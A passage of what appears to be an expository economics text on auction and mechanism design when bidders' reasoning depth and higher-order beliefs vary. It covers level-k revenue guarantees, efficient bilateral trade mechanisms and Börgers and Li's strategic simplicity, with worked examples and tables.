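If they are second-order rational, Ann expects Bob to announce at least 200. She would lose by announcing 100, so she can announce more to collect a bigger reward. But if she announces 200 with belief level 0 and the fixed order favours her, she could win the tie and pay 200 for something worth 100 to her. She therefore announces 200 with belief level 1. In effect, she reports that she doesn't want the object at 200 but is sure that somebody does. Bob wins and pays 200, so the seller gets the whole gain from the trade, minus the rewards.

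Chen, Micali and Pass (2015) explain in *Supplement to “Tight Revenue Bounds with Possibilistic Beliefs and Level-k Rationality”* why the whole-number rule matters. If fractions were allowed, Ann could keep moving closer to 200 without reaching it, so no announcement would be her best one.

### A price that rises with every order of rationality

When both bidders know everything, a seller gains nothing more from using the second layer of belief than from using the first alone. In another example from Chen and colleagues, each of a hundred layers increases the seller's gain.

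Ann now values the object at 0 and Bob values it at 100. Bob knows the true situation. Ann considers it possible, but she also considers it possible that Bob values the object at 1 and is certain that she values it at 2. The Ann this Bob imagines is certain that Bob values it at 3, and the chain continues until it reaches two people who both value the object at 100 and know it.

If Ann is only first-order rational, she announces 0. If she is second-order rational, she expects Bob to announce at least 1, since he values the object at either 1 or 100. She can therefore announce 1 with belief level 1 and still be sure of losing. If she is third-order rational, she reasons that if Bob values the object at 1, he would expect her to announce at least 2 and would announce 2 to increase his reward. She therefore expects him to announce at least 2 whichever value he has, so she announces 2 with belief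 level 2.

| Order of rationality of both bidders | Ann's value and belief level | Price Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, level 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, level 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, level 2 | 2 |
| k, up to 100 | k − 1, level k − 1 | k − 1 |
| 101 | 100, level 100 | 100 |

The seller earns more from one row to the next only because the bidders have more confidence in each other's rationality. Everyone's values and beliefs about values stay the same.

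### The guarantee and its limit

In the first of two theorems, Chen and colleagues prove that this one auction earns at least Gₖ − ε whenever every bidder is rational to order k + 1, for any k up to a maximum that the seller sets. The seller doesn't need to know the bidders' order of rationality. If they reason less deeply than the seller hoped, the auction still earns at least G₁ minus the rewards when they are second-order rational, and at least G₀ minus the rewards when they are first-order rational.

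The proof assumes only that bidders avoid an announcement if some other announcement would earn more in every case they consider possible. They don't need to maximise an expected payoff. The main step shows that a bidder can safely announce gₖ with the lowest belief level that supports it. If gₖ is above the bidder's own value, the bidder is certain that someone else has grounds to announce at least as much at a lower belief level. That person would win any tie, so the bidder expects to lose the auction and keep the larger reward.

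The second theorem concerns auctions in which every bidder has a choice that avoids a loss whatever the others do. No such auction can guarantee Gₖ if two bidders are rational only to order k, even if everyone else reasons further. The shortfall can be almost as large as the highest value the object could have.

The argument is easiest to follow for k = 1. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob has any use for an object, but each is certain that the other values it at 100, so G₁ is 100. In a second situation, neither wants the object and both know this. A first-order rational bidder makes no assumption about how the other's value affects the other's behaviour, so any behaviour possible in one situation is also possible in the other. In the second situation, each bidder can choose an announcement that avoids a loss. Since the object is worth nothing to either of them, the seller then makes no money.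 The same two announcements are possible in the first situation, so the seller can't count on any revenue there either. For larger k, the proof moves the value of 100 further along the chain of beliefs, just beyond what bidders of order k take into account.

Together the theorems show that each order of rationality makes a new revenue guarantee possible, but they don't identify the best auction for bidders of a given order. Chen and colleagues leave that problem open, along with whether some auction could still guarantee Gₖ if only one bidder fell short of the required order.

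### Where the extra revenue comes from

Under a common prior, every benchmark above G₁ equals G₁, because nobody ever rules out the true situation and everyone knows this. If Ann is certain that somebody values the object at 200, then somebody does. When Bob learns that Ann is certain of this, he learns only that somebody values the object at 200, which is first-order information. Beliefs about beliefs can add to the price only if someone thinks that someone else may be mistaken. In the hundred-layer example, both bidders' own beliefs allow for the truth, but Ann suspects that Bob may be wrong about what she wants.

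Even G₁ may be no higher than G₀. In the earlier example of two bidders who each value an object at 10 or 40, every combination of values is possible, so neither bidder can be certain that the other values the object at more than 10. All the benchmarks therefore equal the second-highest value, which is 22 on average. The dominant-strategy auction in that example earned 25 without using the bidders' beliefs. Chen and colleagues accept that when bidders have probabilities in mind, a well-chosen auction that uses those probabilities should do better than theirs. Their auction is meant for bidders who can say what is possible but not how likely it is.

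*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) extends Chung and Ely's worst-case argument for ignoring beliefs to a wider class of problems. One condition is that people who differ only in their beliefs are all most tempted by the same lie. If they are most tempted by different lies, asking about beliefs can sometimes help.

The seller gains most when bidders have false beliefs. Chen and colleagues change the hundred-layer example so that both bidders value the object at 0, but Ann is certain that Bob values it at 1 and holds the rest of the chain of beliefs. If both are rational to order 101, Ann announces 100 because she expects Bob to outbid her or win the tie. Bob knows what she believes and announces 99, so Ann wins and pays the seller 99.

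Mistaken beliefs can also give the object to the bidder who values it less. Suppose Ann values it at 0 and Bob values it at 100, but Ann is certain that Bob values it at 200, and Bob knows she believes this. If both are third-order rational, Ann may announce 200 with belief level 1, and Bob may announce 200 with belief level 2. Ann then wins the tie and pays 200.

Chen and colleagues reply to this objection that Ann took part willingly and expected to gain, like a rational investor who loses money in the stock market. They add that the designer works for the seller and would be doing a poor job by passing up revenue. They also point to the original version of the hundred-layer example, which shows that revenue can rise with the order of rationality even when both bidders' beliefs allow for the truth.

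These answers defend the seller's conduct, but they don't settle whether such revenue is a sensible goal. Sompolinsky, Newman and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) when they designed an auction for automated financial trades in which bidders disagree about how likely certain events are. A seller could profit from bets on such disagreements, so the researchers measure their auctions against a benchmark that excludes betting revenue. By that standard, selling a worthless object for 99 would presumably not count as a success.

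Disagreement can raise revenue without a long chain of reasoning. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) gives an example in which each of two bidders is convinced that the other will see her bid before responding. No common prior could produce both beliefs, and the seller may then earn more than the Myerson optimum, the highest expected revenue in the standard model. The paper also shows that the seller cannot exceed this optimum under a common prior. Inconsistent beliefs also make the higher layers valuable in the auctions of Chen and colleagues, but there the seller needs bidders to reason deeply to collect the extra revenue.

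### Acting on a fraction of a cent

The guarantee also depends on bidders responding to tiny rewards. Suppose the seller in the 100/200 example sets ε at one dollar. Ann's reward is 49.75 cents if she announces 100 with belief level 0 and 49.88 cents if she announces 200 with belief level 1. She therefore raises the price by $100 to earn about an eighth of a cent more.

If she is certain that Bob will announce at least 200, she has no reason to avoid the higher announcement. But if he might announce 150, she could win and lose $50. A chance of about one in 40,000 that he will do so is enough to make the higher announcement not worth making. Most participants in Friedenberg and Kneeland's experiment had far larger doubts about their opponents.

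Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their auction requires people to act on any difference in payoff, however small. They reply that the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism and many others share this weakness, and that a designer can't guard against every departure from the model at once. In their supplement, they add that the seller could pay out a fixed share of the price instead of a fixed sum. This would make the rewards more noticeable in a large sale, but the seller would give up the same share of the guaranteed revenue.

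Securing G₂ requires third-order rationality from every bidder, and securing G₃ requires fourth-order rationality. Kneeland found third-order rationality in 44 per cent of participants and fourth-order rationality in 22 per cent. In the hundred-layer example, securing the last dollar requires rationality of order 101.

A seller can also profit from bidders' beliefs under weaker assumptions about their reasoning. Chen's *Mechanism Design with Possibilistic Beliefs* describes an earlier auction, developed with Micali, that uses only first-order beliefs and requires only that bidders be rational and believe the others are rational. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Leveraging Possibilistic Beliefs in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions*, make the same assumption for sales of many goods at once. Their mechanism guarantees the seller at least half of what the best-informed bidder could be sure of earning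 by selling the goods to the other bidders at take-it-or-leave-it prices.

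## Designing for agents of limited depth

Since few people reason more than two or three steps in a new game, a designer might plan for level-k play instead of equilibrium. This looks promising because some of the best-known limits in mechanism design concern equilibrium play. For example, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller have private values, no mechanism can ensure every worthwhile trade in equilibrium unless an outsider subsidises the traders or forces them to take part. This limit might not apply to traders who don't play an equilibrium.

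### Succeeding at every combination of levels

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, asked which social choice functions a designer can implement when people follow the level-k model. Their designer believes that nobody reasons beyond some level K, which is at least 2, but doesn't know who is at which level. A mechanism implements a social choice function f up to level K if it meets two conditions:

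- Everyone has a best response at each level from 1 to K.
- Every combination of these levels, and every way of choosing between equally good responses, leads to the outcome that f prescribes.

With two people and K = 3, the mechanism has to succeed for all nine combinations of levels 1 to 3, but not for level-0 players.

### The level-k revelation principle

De Clippel and colleagues prove that any function a designer can implement in this sense is Bayesian incentive compatible, so a designer who relied on equilibrium could have implemented it too. This is true even if the designer can choose the level-0 anchor as well as the mechanism. The proof is short:

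1. Suppose a mechanism implements f, and Ann is at level 2. She expects everyone else to play as level-1 players do.
2. Since the mechanism works for every combination of levels, Ann expects the outcome that f prescribes for her true type and the others' true types.
3. If she sent the message that a level-2 player of another type would send, she would expect the outcome that f prescribes for that other type.
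4. Her own message is a best response, so she can't prefer the outcome in step 3.

Ann may be wrong about how deeply the others reason, but she is right about the outcome. If tᵢ is her type, t′ᵢ is any other type she might imitate and t₋ᵢ stands for the others' types, step 4 means that

E[uᵢ(f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), t)] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ), t)],

where E is her average over the others' possible types. This is Bayesian incentive compatibility.

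Ties make the condition slightly stronger. If Ann were indifferent between the two messages, both would be best responses, and the mechanism would have to produce the right outcome with either. The two types would then have to lead to the same outcome. So whenever imitating another type could change the outcome, Ann must strictly prefer not to. De Clippel and colleagues call the full condition strict-if-responsive Bayesian incentive compatibility, or SIRBIC. It still allows indifference when the outcome stays the same. In an auction with a reserve price, for example, bidders with values below the reserve get nothing whichever low value they report.

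Limited depth therefore makes almost nothing new possible for a designer who wants one definite outcome in each situation and can't rule out a level-2 person facing level-1 opponents.

### Truthful and random anchors

SIRBIC is also sufficient if people expect others to be honest by instinct. The designer can ask everyone for their type and apply f. A level-1 player expects honest reports and does best by reporting honestly, or by giving another report with the same effect. A level-2 player expects this and does the same, as do players at every higher level.

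The simple version can fail if people imagine level-0 players choosing at random, because random reports may be distributed differently from true types. De Clippel and colleagues solve this by asking each person to report a type and a number between −1 and 1. A person's reported type counts only if their number is a whole-number multiple of everyone else's. Otherwise, the designer replaces the reported type with a random draw from the true distribution of types.

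Zero is a multiple of every number, so sending zero guarantees that a report counts. A level-1 player expects others to send random numbers, which will almost never be multiples of her own. She therefore expects the designer to replace their reports with draws from the true distribution, which gives her the same odds as if they were honest. Her best response is to report honestly and send zero. A level-2 player expects others to do this and does the same.

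This works for continuous social choice functions when people's types are independent and affect only their own preferences. Outside such settings, random anchors can make even a goal that everyone shares impossible to achieve. Suppose two people each have type a or b with equal probability, and both want outcome x if their types match and y if they differ. A level-1 player who expects a random message learns nothing from it about the other's type. Whichever type she is, she thinks x and y are equally likely to be right, so no mechanism gives her a reason to reveal her type.

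De Clippel and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these constructions. In the mechanism with numbers, zero might stand out so much that people expect even unthinking players to choose it. Level-1 players would then expect random type reports to count, and might no longer want to report honestly. The designer could change the rule so that reports count if the number is on a given list, but nobody knows which anchor people would adopt there either. The revelation principle avoids this problem because it holds for every anchor.

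### Trading when the designer knows the levels

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015, final version 2021), Crawford found more room for improvement by letting the outcome depend on the traders' levels. Suppose a buyer's value V and a seller's cost C are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The traders use a double auction that sets the price halfway between the bid and the ask.

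A level-1 buyer expects a random ask, so if he bids b, he expects to trade with probability b/100 at an average price of 3b/4. He maximises b(V − 3b/4) by bidding two-thirds of his value, V. A level-1 seller similarly asks for 2C/3 + 33.3. Level-2 traders expect these offers and are less aggressive. Buyers bid 2V/3 + 11.1 and sellers ask for 2C/3 + 22.2 whenever they think they have a chance of trading. The table compares the results with the best equilibrium. The average gain includes pairs who don't trade.

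| Traders | Value must exceed cost by | Chance of trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | 50 | 12.5% | 8.3 |
| One level 1, one level 2 | 33.3 | 22.2% | 12.3 |
| Equilibrium | 25 | 28.1% | 14.1 |
| Both level 2 | 16.7 | 34.7% | 15.4 |
| Every worthwhile trade | 0 | 50% | 16.7 |

(Crawford gives a gain equivalent to 4.2 for two level-1 traders, but the rule that they trade whenever the gap is at least 50 implies 8.3.)

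Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis shows that no mechanism can achieve more than 14.1 in equilibrium in this example. Two level-2 traders exceed that because each overestimates how aggressive the other will be. This doesn't contradict the level-k revelation principle, because the double auction produces different outcomes for different combinations of levels and so doesn't implement a single social choice function.

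For level-1 traders, the designer should ask for values directly. Suppose the traders report v and c, and the sale goes ahead at a price of (v + c)/3 + 16.7 if v exceeds c by at least 25. In equilibrium, this gives the same outcomes as the double auction. Level-1 traders expect random reports between 0 and 100, which is how honest reports are distributed in this example, so they report honestly. Their average gain rises from 8.3 to 14.1.

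Two mechanisms that are equivalent in equilibrium can perform very differently with level-k traders, because the available choices affect what people expect from level 0. This is why the usual revelation principle, which lets economists study only mechanisms in which people report honestly, fails. A designer who knows the traders' levels can use their errors to help them trade without actively misleading them, which Crawford calls "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs."

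### Trading when the levels are unknown

When values are evenly spread, asking for them directly still works even if the designer doesn't know the agents' levels, because honesty is the best response at every level above 0. This result depends on the even spread. If most costs are low, a level-1 buyer still expects evenly spread cost reports, while a level-2 buyer who expects honest reports expects mostly low ones.

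Crawford concludes that, outside special cases, a designer who wants honest reports from level 1 and at least one higher level must use a posted price, possibly one drawn at random. The best choice is a single fixed price. When values are almost evenly spread, a price of 50 gives an average gain of about 12.5, and Crawford considers the loss compared with 14.1 modest. The designer also does not have to worry about anyone's level, because honesty is a dominant strategy.

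Crawford's proof of this result in the 2019 draft is weak where it treats a buyer's expected payment as changing with the buyer's value in the same way at every level. If the payment depends on the seller's report, buyers with different beliefs about that report will expect different payments. Bets like those in Crémer and McLean's auction might therefore make honesty the best response at several levels without a posted price. The case for posted prices is stronger if the designer can't use such bets or doesn't know what people at each level believe.

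A designer might also accept some dishonest reports. If nearly all traders are at level 2, the double auction gives an average gain of about 15.4, although it performs worse for the few at other levels.

### A table of prices that always produces efficient trade

*Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) shows that a designer can sometimes ensure every worthwhile trade without knowing anyone's level. In Kneeland's example, the seller's cost is 2 or 6 and the buyer's value is 3 or 7, all equally likely. They should trade unless the value is 3 and the cost is 6.

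No mechanism achieves this in equilibrium if neither trader may ever lose by taking part. A buyer with value 3 can pay at most 3, and a seller with cost 6 must receive at least 6. Let p be the price when the value is 7 and the cost is 2, and make the other two prices as favourable to honesty as possible by setting them at 3 and 6:

- By reporting honestly, the buyer with value 7 earns 7 − p or 1, depending on the seller's cost. If he claims a value of 3, he earns 4 or nothing. He is honest only if p is at most 4.
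- By reporting honestly, the seller with cost 2 earns p − 2 or 1. If she claims a cost of 6, she earns 4 or nothing. She is honest only if p is at least 5.

No price satisfies both. Now suppose each trader is at level 1 or level 2 and assumes level-0 players choose at random. Kneeland's designer offers each side four options and announces this table of prices, in which a dash means no trade.

| Buyer's choice | Seller: spare | Seller: 2, level 1 | Seller: 2, level 2 | Seller: 6 |
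|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 4.5 | 7 | 3 | – |
| 7, level 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 7, level 2 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 3 | – | 3 | 3 | – |

A level-1 buyer with value 7 thinks all four columns are equally likely. The second row earns him 5, 2.5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.375, which is more than any other row would earn him. A level-2 buyer with value 7 expects a level-1 seller to choose the second column if her cost is 2 and the last if it is 6. His best choice is the third row, which earns him 4 or 1, an average of 2.5. The same reasoning applies to sellers, and buyers with value 3 and sellers with cost 6 choose the options that state their true value or cost. Every worthwhile trade then takes place at every combination of levels 1 and 2, and nobody loses money.

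The mechanism succeeds because the level-2 traders expect different prices. When the value is 7 and the cost is 2, the buyer expects to pay 3 and the seller expects to receive 6, so both conditions that conflicted in equilibrium hold. If two level-2 traders meet, they trade at 4.5.

De Clippel and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out because Kneeland's designer wants efficient trade but doesn't care about the price. If the designer wanted a particular price for each combination of value and cost, Kneeland's conditions would reduce to Bayesian incentive compatibility too. Kneeland extends the result to any number of evenly spaced values and any maximum level. The same mechanism works for people who expect a mixture of lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, and it works whatever people believe about the other side's value or cost.

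The mechanism is much more sensitive to how people imagine level 0. Nobody at level 1 or 2 chooses the spare options. They exist to influence level-1 traders, who expect the other trader to choose one a quarter of the time. If a level-1 buyer with value 7 instead assumes that the seller never chooses the spare option and is equally likely to choose any of the other three, his best choice is to claim a value of 3, which prevents a worthwhile trade with a seller whose cost is 6. Deeper reasoning also causes problems in the small table, because a level-3 seller with cost 2 does better by claiming a cost of 6 than by choosing either honest option. Kneeland's general mechanism can add options for higher levels, but the designer still has to know the maximum level.

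### Reserve prices and an "exotic" auction

In 2009, Vincent Crawford, Tamar Kugler, Zvika Neeman and Ady Pauzner studied first-price auctions, in which the winner pays their own bid, with two bidders at the same level. According to de Clippel and colleagues' account of this work, the best reserve price could be higher or lower than in equilibrium, depending on how values are distributed, and the seller could sometimes earn more than the equilibrium maximum if enough pairs of bidders were at level 1 with random anchors.

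For example, suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 100, and the chance that a value is below x is √(x/100), so half of all values are below 25. In equilibrium, the most the seller can earn on average is about 26.5, with a reserve price of 44.4. Suppose instead that both bidders are at level 1 and expect a rival who bids at random between the reserve price r and 100. A bidder with value v then bids (v + r)/2. The seller's best reserve price falls to 33.3, and average revenue rises to a figure that is also 33.3.

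The gain depends on knowing the bidders' level. If both are at level 2, they expect a level-1 rival and bid less, so the same auction earns only 24.1. A second-price auction with a reserve of 44.4 would earn 26.5 from bidders at any level above 0, because bidding their true value is a dominant strategy.

Crawford, Kugler, Neeman and Pauzner also designed an "exotic auction", which can earn the seller an arbitrarily large amount if both bidders' levels are odd numbers but earns nothing otherwise. They doubted that it was realistic. In theory, a designer could exploit predictable errors in bidders' beliefs to extract that much revenue, but the seller would earn nothing if one bidder reasoned one step further.

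### Treating people differently by depth

In Kneeland's table, when a level-1 seller has cost 2, a level-1 buyer with value 7 pays 4.5, while a level-2 buyer with the same value pays 3. De Clippel and colleagues see no normative justification for such differences, since how deeply people reason doesn't determine what they want. They also warn that a designer who relies on a mistaken estimate of people's levels could suffer serious losses.

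Crawford replies that economists have few precedents for how to treat levels of reasoning, and that in other problems with private information they seldom insist on treating different types equally. Familiar mechanisms also treat levels differently. In the ordinary double auction, a buyer with value 60 bids 40 at level 1 and 51.1 at level 2, so the buyer's results depend on level. Banning every difference that results from depth of reasoning would rule out many auctions already in use.

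The practical objection, that a designer can't easily predict people's levels of reasoning in a new mechanism, is harder to answer because those levels often change from one type of game to another. A designer who has run the same mechanism many times with similar people might know their levels well enough to tailor the mechanism to them, although those people may by then have learned to play differently.

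### What small errors about beliefs cost

Limited depth has a clearer advantage when the designer is slightly wrong about what people believe. Continuous implementation requires the outcome to stay close to the intended one when people's beliefs, at every order, are close to those the designer assumed. Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux showed in 2012 that this is very hard to achieve in strict equilibrium, where each person's choice is better for them than any alternative. De Clippel and colleagues show in their companion paper that with level-k players and truthful anchors, the social choice function only has to be continuous and satisfy SIRBIC.

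They illustrate the difference with a good that is worth $50 to a buyer if its quality is low and $60 if it is high. The seller has no use for it. The designer thinks both sides know the quality and wants them to trade at $25 if it is low and $30 if it is high. Under one simple rule, the designer asks both for the quality and cancels the trade if their answers differ. Each side then does strictly better by answering honestly if it expects the other to do so.

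Other people aren't certain of the quality. Someone of type 2 thinks low and high quality are equally likely but is sure that the other person knows it is low. Someone of type 3 thinks high quality has a probability of two-thirds and is sure that the other person is type 2. In general, type n thinks the probability of high quality is 1 − 1/n and is sure of facing type n − 1. When n is large, a person's beliefs at every order up to a very high one are almost the same as those of someone who knows that the quality is high.

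But in equilibrium, they all trade at $25. A type-2 seller cares only about money and expects to meet a buyer who knows the quality is low, so she has the same incentives as a seller who knows it is low. A type-2 buyer expects the seller to act as if the quality is low, and he wants the good at least as much as a buyer who knows it is low. The designer therefore can't give either of them a deal different from the low-quality one. Type-3 traders expect to meet someone who gets that deal, so the same argument applies to them, then to type 4, and so on. The price is still $25 for type 1,000, who is 99.9 per cent sure the quality is high, but jumps to $30 for people who know it is high.

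A level-k player doesn't follow the chain that far. A type-1,000 player at level 1 expects type 999, who is almost certain of high quality, to report honestly. At level 3, she considers only the next three people in the chain, who are all nearly as certain. She would need almost a thousand steps to reach someone who thinks low quality is likely. Whatever the maximum level is, the designer can therefore bring the outcome as close as desired to a trade at $30 for types far enough along the chain.

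The general equilibrium condition is restrictive. When everyone knows the facts, it is a stronger form of Maskin monotonicity, which requires that an outcome the designer wants in one situation remain the wanted outcome in another if nobody has come to like it less compared with the alternatives. The example violates this because the buyer likes buying at $25 even more when the quality is high, but the designer then wants a price of $30. De Clippel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that, in equilibrium, the designer must give incentives to everyone outside the model, including people with very unusual beliefs. With level-k players, the designer doesn't need everyone outside the model to be honest, as long as people whose beliefs are close to the model's produce outcomes close to the intended ones.

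This robustness still takes careful design, because a level-2 player's choice can change abruptly when her beliefs change slightly. A mechanism that works when the designer is exactly right may therefore fail under small errors. De Clippel and colleagues show how to construct a mechanism that tolerates such errors, and they obtain similar results with random anchors in many settings where each person's information affects only their own preferences. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's trading problem, for example, such a mechanism can come close to the best equilibrium outcome under fairly standard conditions on the distributions of values and costs.

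### Requiring success with every anchor

These results protect the designer against errors about beliefs and levels, but not against every error about the anchor. In 2016, Rene Saran studied the stricter requirement that the designer's outcome occur whatever people imagine level-0 players doing. Saran assumed that people know one another's preferences but can reason only to a limited depth.

A designer who knows that people reason only a few steps, but not where they start, has to allow for a level-1 player who expects any behaviour from the others. The mechanism must lead even that player to the right choice. De Clippel and colleagues report Saran's conclusion that, when each person's possible preferences don't depend on anyone else's, the social choice function still has to be strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is a dominant strategy. It also has to satisfy strong non-bossiness, which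 means, roughly, that nobody can change the outcome with a report that leaves them equally well off.

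## Mechanisms in which higher-order beliefs do not matter

A designer who wants a mechanism to work whatever participants believe about one another must rely on dominant strategies, which often leave very few mechanisms to choose from. Börgers and Li's strategic simplicity relaxes this requirement by one step, so that participants may need beliefs about what the others want but never about what the others believe.

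### What dominant strategies rule out

*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) shows that posted prices are essentially the only dominant-strategy mechanisms for voluntary trade between one buyer and one seller when no outsider adds or takes money. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) contains a short proof for mechanisms that don't use chance. Suppose a mechanism arranges a trade when the seller's cost is 10 and the buyer's value is 40, and also when the cost is 60 and the value is 90.

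1. The mechanism must also arrange a trade when the cost is 10 and the value is 90, because with dominant strategies a lower cost or a higher value can't prevent a trade.
2. When the cost is 10, buyers with values of 40 and 90 must pay the same price, or one of them would gain by imitating the other. That price is at most 40.
3. When the value is 90, sellers with costs of 10 and 60 must receive the same price for the same reason. That price is at least 60.
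4. When the cost is 10 and the value is 90, the seller therefore receives at least 20 more than the buyer pays.

If nobody subsidizes trade, no seller who ever trades can have a cost above the value of any buyer who ever trades. A single posted price between those costs and values then allows every trade that the original mechanism allowed.

With money from an outsider, the designer could do much better by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Honesty would be a dominant strategy and every worthwhile trade would take place, but a trade between a seller with cost 20 and a buyer with value 80 would need a subsidy of 60.

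How much of the possible gains from trade a posted price loses depends on what the designer knows. In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) reports Preston McAfee's result that when the median cost is no higher than the median value, any price between the two secures at least half of those gains. When the median cost is higher, even the best price may secure almost none of them.

The restriction is harsher in voting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only voting system without an element of chance that gives everyone a dominant strategy is a dictatorship. Any other such system sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences. Mark Satterthwaite published a similar theorem in 1975.

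Suppose a voter in a plurality election likes c best, then b, then a. She should vote for b if the others are evenly split between a and b, but for c if they are evenly split between b and c. Her best vote depends on theirs, and theirs may depend on how they expect her to vote. With only two options, majority voting gives everyone a dominant strategy, so voters don't need to predict each other's votes.

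### Beliefs about preferences and beliefs about choices

Börgers and Li distinguish two kinds of belief that a participant might hold. A utility belief, which we have called a first-order belief, is about the others' preferences. A strategic belief is a probability distribution over what the others will do. Participants need a strategic belief to choose a best response, but they may not be able to derive it from a utility belief alone.

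Börgers and Li connect utility beliefs to strategic beliefs by assuming that everyone is certain that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A strategic belief is compatible with a utility belief if a player with that utility belief could hold it under this assumption. In an example from their slides, another player, here called Bob, can choose L, M or R and has one of two sets of preferences. L and M are undominated under the first set, and M and R under the second. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to have either set.

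| Ann's belief about Bob's choice | Compatible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L or R, with even odds | Yes | He might choose L with the first preferences and R with the second |
| M for certain | Yes | He might choose M with either |
| L for certain | No | L is dominated with the second preferences |

To choose between the first two beliefs, Ann would have to think about what Bob expects from her. A mechanism is strategically simple if she never has to make that choice. Let uᵢ be a participant's utility function, μᵢ their utility belief and σᵢ a strategic belief, and let BRᵢ be the set of undominated strategies that maximise their expected payoff. The requirement is that for every participant i, every uᵢ and every μᵢ,

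⋂ BRᵢ(uᵢ, σᵢ) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every σᵢ compatible with μᵢ. In words, at least one strategy must be optimal against all the compatible strategic beliefs.

Every dominant-strategy mechanism passes this test, because a dominant strategy is optimal against any belief. Other mechanisms can pass it too, including some whose outcomes depend on what participants believe about each other's preferences. Bergemann and Morris's robustness condition is stricter, because it requires a rule to work without relying on beliefs of any order.

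Strategic simplicity resembles two rounds of iterated dominance, in which participants rule out the others' weakly dominated strategies and then look for a best response to those that remain. This takes second-order rationality, as level-2 reasoning does, but the designer doesn't have to guess how level-0 players behave.

### The price cap

Börgers and Li illustrate the idea with a price cap. The designer sets a maximum price, the seller either refuses to trade or names a price no higher than the cap, and the buyer accepts or rejects the seller's price.

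Suppose the seller's cost is 20, the cap is 80, and she thinks every buyer value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. Her best ask is 60, the same as without the cap. The table compares the result with the outcome under a posted price of 80.

| | Posted price of 80 | Price cap of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 80 | 60 |
| Chance of trade | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Seller's expected gain | 12 | 16 |
| Buyer's expected gain | 2 | 8 |

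The seller needs no second-order belief because, unlike in a double auction, the buyer sees her price before he decides. If his value is 70, he should accept a price of 60 whatever he thinks her cost is and whatever he thinks she believes about him. Two sellers with the same cost and the same belief about his value should therefore ask for the same price, even if all their higher-order beliefs differ.

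A price cap of 80 also never prevents a trade that a posted price of 80 would allow. A seller who would accept 80 can still ask for it, and she lowers the price only if she expects to gain.

But a designer who knows the distributions might do just as well with a different posted price. Suppose the cost is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The average gain from trade is then 12.5 with a cap of 80 and 8 with a posted price of 80. A posted price of 50 also gives 12.5. The cap here protects against a poor choice of price. Any cap from 50 to 100 gives 12.5, because sellers who know how buyers' values are distributed make up for the designer's ignorance.

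Hartline describes a mechanism that can extend this protection to much less convenient distributions by randomly picking the buyer or the seller to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Neither trader needs more than a first-order belief, whichever one is picked. If cost and value are independent, and the trader making the offer knows the distribution of the other's cost or value, this mechanism achieves at least half of what the best equilibrium of any mechanism could achieve without an outside subsidy.

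Hartline's sources credit the short proof to Ilya Segal. No voluntary mechanism can give a trader more than making the offer does. Each trader is picked to make the offer half the time, so together they earn at least half of the best mechanism's total.

The coin toss's worst case is less certain when the benchmark is making every worthwhile trade. Hartline puts it between about 37 and 46 per cent of the possible gains. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) is another attempt to determine it, but the exact figure is still unknown. No posted price can guarantee any fixed percentage, even if the designer tailors it to the distributions, because the designer never sees either trader's actual cost or value. A trader making an offer knows their own and can take it into account.

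### Local dictators

In their main theorem, Börgers and Li show that every strategically simple mechanism has a dictator once we fix how each participant ranks the outcomes and remove the strategies that are weakly dominated given those rankings. Each of the dictator's remaining strategies leads to one definite outcome, whichever remaining strategies the others choose. They call this person a local dictator because a different set of rankings may have a different dictator.

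In the price-cap example, suppose the cost is 20 and the value is 70. The buyer's only undominated strategy is to accept any price up to 70. If the seller asks for 60, they trade at 60, and if she asks for 75, they don't trade, so she is the local dictator. In a double auction with the same cost and value, an ask of 40 might lead to many different prices, depending on the bid. The same is true of a bid of 50, depending on the ask, so neither trader is a local dictator.

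The proof starts with a participant who has two undominated strategies and adjusts her utility belief until she is indifferent between them. If the payoff difference between the two depended on which undominated strategy an opponent used, she could break the tie by changing her guess about the opponent's choice, without changing her belief about his preferences. Neither strategy would then be optimal for every belief about his choice that is compatible with her utility belief.

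The difference must therefore be the same against all the opponent's undominated strategies. If her preference between the outcomes could have any strength, this is possible only if her two strategies always lead to the same outcome or the opponent's choice doesn't affect the outcome.

This argument depends on a richness condition with two parts. If someone might rank the outcomes in a certain order, the designer must allow for every strength of preference consistent with that order. The designer must also allow for every belief about which of the possible preferences the others have.

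The condition seems reasonable for voting, where a designer may have no idea how strongly people feel. It is less natural in markets, where it excludes the standard assumption that traders care only about their average monetary gain, because that assumption allows only one attitude to risk. The condition also excludes the assumption that everyone regards the others' preferences as independent of each other. Börgers and Li found no useful version of the theorem without the condition.

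A designer can sometimes achieve much more if the condition fails. Börgers and Li cite earlier work by Matthew Jackson, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava, and by Tomas Sjöström. They showed that, in certain economic settings, a designer can implement any social choice function in two rounds of elimination if participants know one another's preferences. These mechanisms are strategically simple for people with that knowledge, but not necessarily for anyone else.

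When the condition holds, local dictatorship means that once people's rankings are fixed, the outcome can depend on only one person's strength of preference. So no strategically simple mechanism can always choose the outcome with the highest total utility, because which outcome that is may depend on the strength of several people's preferences.

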